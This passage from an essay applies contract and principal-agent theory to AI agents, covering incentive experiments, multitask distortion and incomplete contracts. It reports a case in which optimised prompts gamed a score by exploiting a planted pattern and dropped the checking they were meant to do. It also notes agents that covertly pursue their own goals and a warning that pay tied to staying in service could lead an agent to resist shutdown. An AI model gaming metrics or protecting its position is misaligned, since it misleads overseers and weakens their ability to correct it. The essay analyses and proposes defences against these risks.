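The whole design has run only in a simulator, where the agent chooses effort by a formula that Su wrote. The design raised the return from 7.1 to 16.7. Removing the part that assigns a suitable model to each task cut the return to 3.6, whereas removing the reward for long service changed it by 0.1%. Raising the bonus rate by half changed the return by 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So most of the gain came from matching models to tasks, even though the simulation was built around incentives.

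Su also ran a small test on real models, with 60 tasks that a program could check. Under neutral instructions, a small DeepSeek model solved 54 of them. When warned that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, it solved 52. That difference is well within chance, but a benefit would have been hard to detect because nearly all the failures were in 15 scheduling tasks, which left little room for improvement on the rest.

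In the other half of the test, the more valuable tasks went to a larger Kimi model with a longer thinking budget, and every failed task got a second attempt. All 60 tasks then succeeded, and the success rate in the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%. The resources cost 4.8 times as much, so the return fell from 6.6 to 1.6. Su correctly presents the improvement as the effect of allocating resources, but it does not show that a model works harder for a reward. Nobody has yet measured a real model's elasticity with respect to pay that depends on its results.

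### When only some of the work can be measured

If models do respond to pay for results, that can be a problem when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, as Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991.

Imagine an agent that writes software and divides its effort between making tests pass, which the buyer can measure, and keeping the code easy to change, which she can't. For a flat fee it willingly puts in eight units of effort, divided however she asks. A ninth unit would cost it 1. If it spends $a$ units on the tests and $b$ on keeping the code easy to change, the work is worth $10(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)$ to her. Leaving out the flat fee, which is the same in every row, the results are:

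| bonus | units on tests | units on clean code | value of the work | bonus paid | buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1.1 per unit on tests | 9 | 0 | 30 | 9.9 | 20.1 |
| 1.1 per unit on either | 4.5 | 4.5 | 42.4 | 9.9 | 32.5 |

The bonus for tests adds one unit of effort and halves what the buyer keeps. Even a bonus of a cent per unit would move all eight units to the tests and reduce the value of the work to 28.3. The contract in the last row requires a way to measure both tasks, and even then the buyer would pay more for the extra effort than it adds in value.

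Flat pay is better here because the agent works willingly without a bonus. If it did nothing for a flat fee, the buyer would prefer the lopsided work a bonus produces to no work at all. Language models resemble the willing agent, since DeepSeek's small model solved 54 of 60 tasks without any promise of reward. Strong incentives therefore add less effort from a model than from a reluctant employee, but can distort its work just as much.

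Malenfant documents a case of this distortion. GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, shows a model its past attempts with their scores and has it rewrite its instructions. When Malenfant applied it to the game with the hidden unsafe options, the score rewarded correct choices but not the checking that was supposed to produce them. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%.

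In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. All three of Muse's rewritten prompts relied on this pattern and included an instruction to take the second-best option. An agent that follows this rule can also do its small job, so it can earn up to 1.00, compared with 0.55 for an agent that queries.

When Malenfant moved the unsafe option at random, the rewritten prompts succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the original prompt. When the unsafe option always had the lowest value, the success rates were 0% and 100%, respectively. With Opus, one of three rewritten prompts kept querying, and the other two relied on the pattern and failed in the same way as Muse's.

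Malenfant planted the pattern, so the case shows how readily optimisation finds such a shortcut but not how common shortcuts are in real work. Hermalin and Katz's condition also covers this case, because the rule produced the same measured results as careful checking with less effort as long as the pattern held. A larger payment for team success would have made the rule and careful checking more attractive by the same amount.

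One reply to this objection is to measure better. Malenfant's method, CREDIT, uses sets of practice cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It gives credit for a query only if a replay without the query would have turned out worse. With prompts from this method, Muse queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. However, Malenfant knew which hidden fact the agent was supposed to find out, and a buyer who doesn't know what she is failing to measure can't build such sets.

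Su suggests using several independent checks. If check $k$ catches a false claim with probability $s_k$, a false claim passes all of them with probability $\prod_k (1 - s_k)$, so three checks that each catch half of the false claims let through one in eight. This works against an agent that lies about its results. It would not have caught Muse, which made the right choices while the pattern held, and it fails if the checks all miss the same false claims.

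### What fills the gaps in a contract

Suppose a company pays a bonus for every week its website stays online. Then a security hole turns up, and the safe response is to take the site down for an hour. The contract doesn't mention security holes, and the bonus rewards leaving the site up. The company could add a clause about them, but there will always be another case that nobody foresaw. Economists call such a contract incomplete.

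When a contract between people has gaps, other arrangements fill them. A court can read in a term that is reasonable, or so obvious that neither side thought to write it down. Ownership settles who decides what the contract doesn't cover, a central idea in the theory Grossman and Hart developed in the 1980s. The two sides can renegotiate, and a contractor who exploits every gap loses customers. Most employees would take the site down without consulting their contract, because they know what their employer would want.

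In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI. They treat the reward that designers give a model as a contract, and attribute to gaps in that contract the problem of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same comparison. It cites experiments in which language models behave as if they maximise expected utility, but concludes that designers still can't be sure what their agents are maximising.

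Courts and reputation constrain a company that runs models much as they constrain any other firm. For the model itself, the closest thing to ownership is a limit on what it may do without asking, like the approval that Su's design requires before an assistant spends money or deletes anything. A person then decides the unforeseen cases, which takes that person's time. This approach works only if the agent's permissions already restrict the harmful action, so it wouldn't have helped with the website, where the danger was in doing nothing.

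The closest thing an AI agent has to an employee's good sense is what training has taught it to care about. In Malenfant's scripted game, Opus and Fable often protected a teammate when the payoffs gave them reason not to, so training covered a gap in the contract. But different models can fill the same gap in opposite ways. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models for advice on identical cases in which breaking a contract and paying compensation would be cheaper than keeping it. One model recommended breaking it 3.9% of the time, and another did so every time. Telling models to act as attorneys made some model families more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely. These models were giving advice and had no contract of their own, but a buyer who relies on a model's judgment to fill gaps should find out how that model tends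 to decide.

AI might also make the gaps in contracts smaller. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a commentary from an American think tank, distinguishes the cost of writing a detailed contract from the cost of checking what happened if there is a dispute. Language models can draft clauses for many more contingencies at almost no cost, but that would help only with cases someone can foresee and later verify.

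### Contracts or training?

Dütting and colleagues describe a growing ecosystem of AI agents and providers that depends on delegation and cooperation, and they see contracts as the way to make both work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that designers of earlier systems could ignore incentives because they gave every agent the same goal. Recent evidence that some agents covertly pursue their own goals makes that assumption unsafe, so the paper proposes changing the rules under which agents interact.

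Phelps and Ranson give another argument for incentives. A developer trains a model on the judgments of a small group (about 40 contractors for GPT-3.5), then offers it to millions of people who want different things. One round of training can't suit them all, but each user could set their own incentives.

Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and who act at a speed and scale that no human agent matches. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it. Su warns that if an agent's future budget depends on staying in service, a capable agent may learn to protect its position, which could make it harder to shut down.

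The experiments suggest that a model must be trained to respond to payoffs before a contract can influence the model itself. Sol follows a stated payoff because of its training, and Lu and colleagues propose extra training to give models explicit preferences that they will act on. An owner who can train a model that well could often train it to do the work properly instead. Payoffs are most useful when many users share one model and each wants something different from it.

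A buyer, by contrast, can't train her provider's model or inspect its instructions, so a contract may be her only way to influence the model, and it works indirectly, through the provider. A provider that earns a bonus for each passed test has a reason to tune its prompts and training to the test, much as GEPA tuned Muse's prompts to the game's score. The model then learns the shortcuts that the contract rewards without having read the contract.
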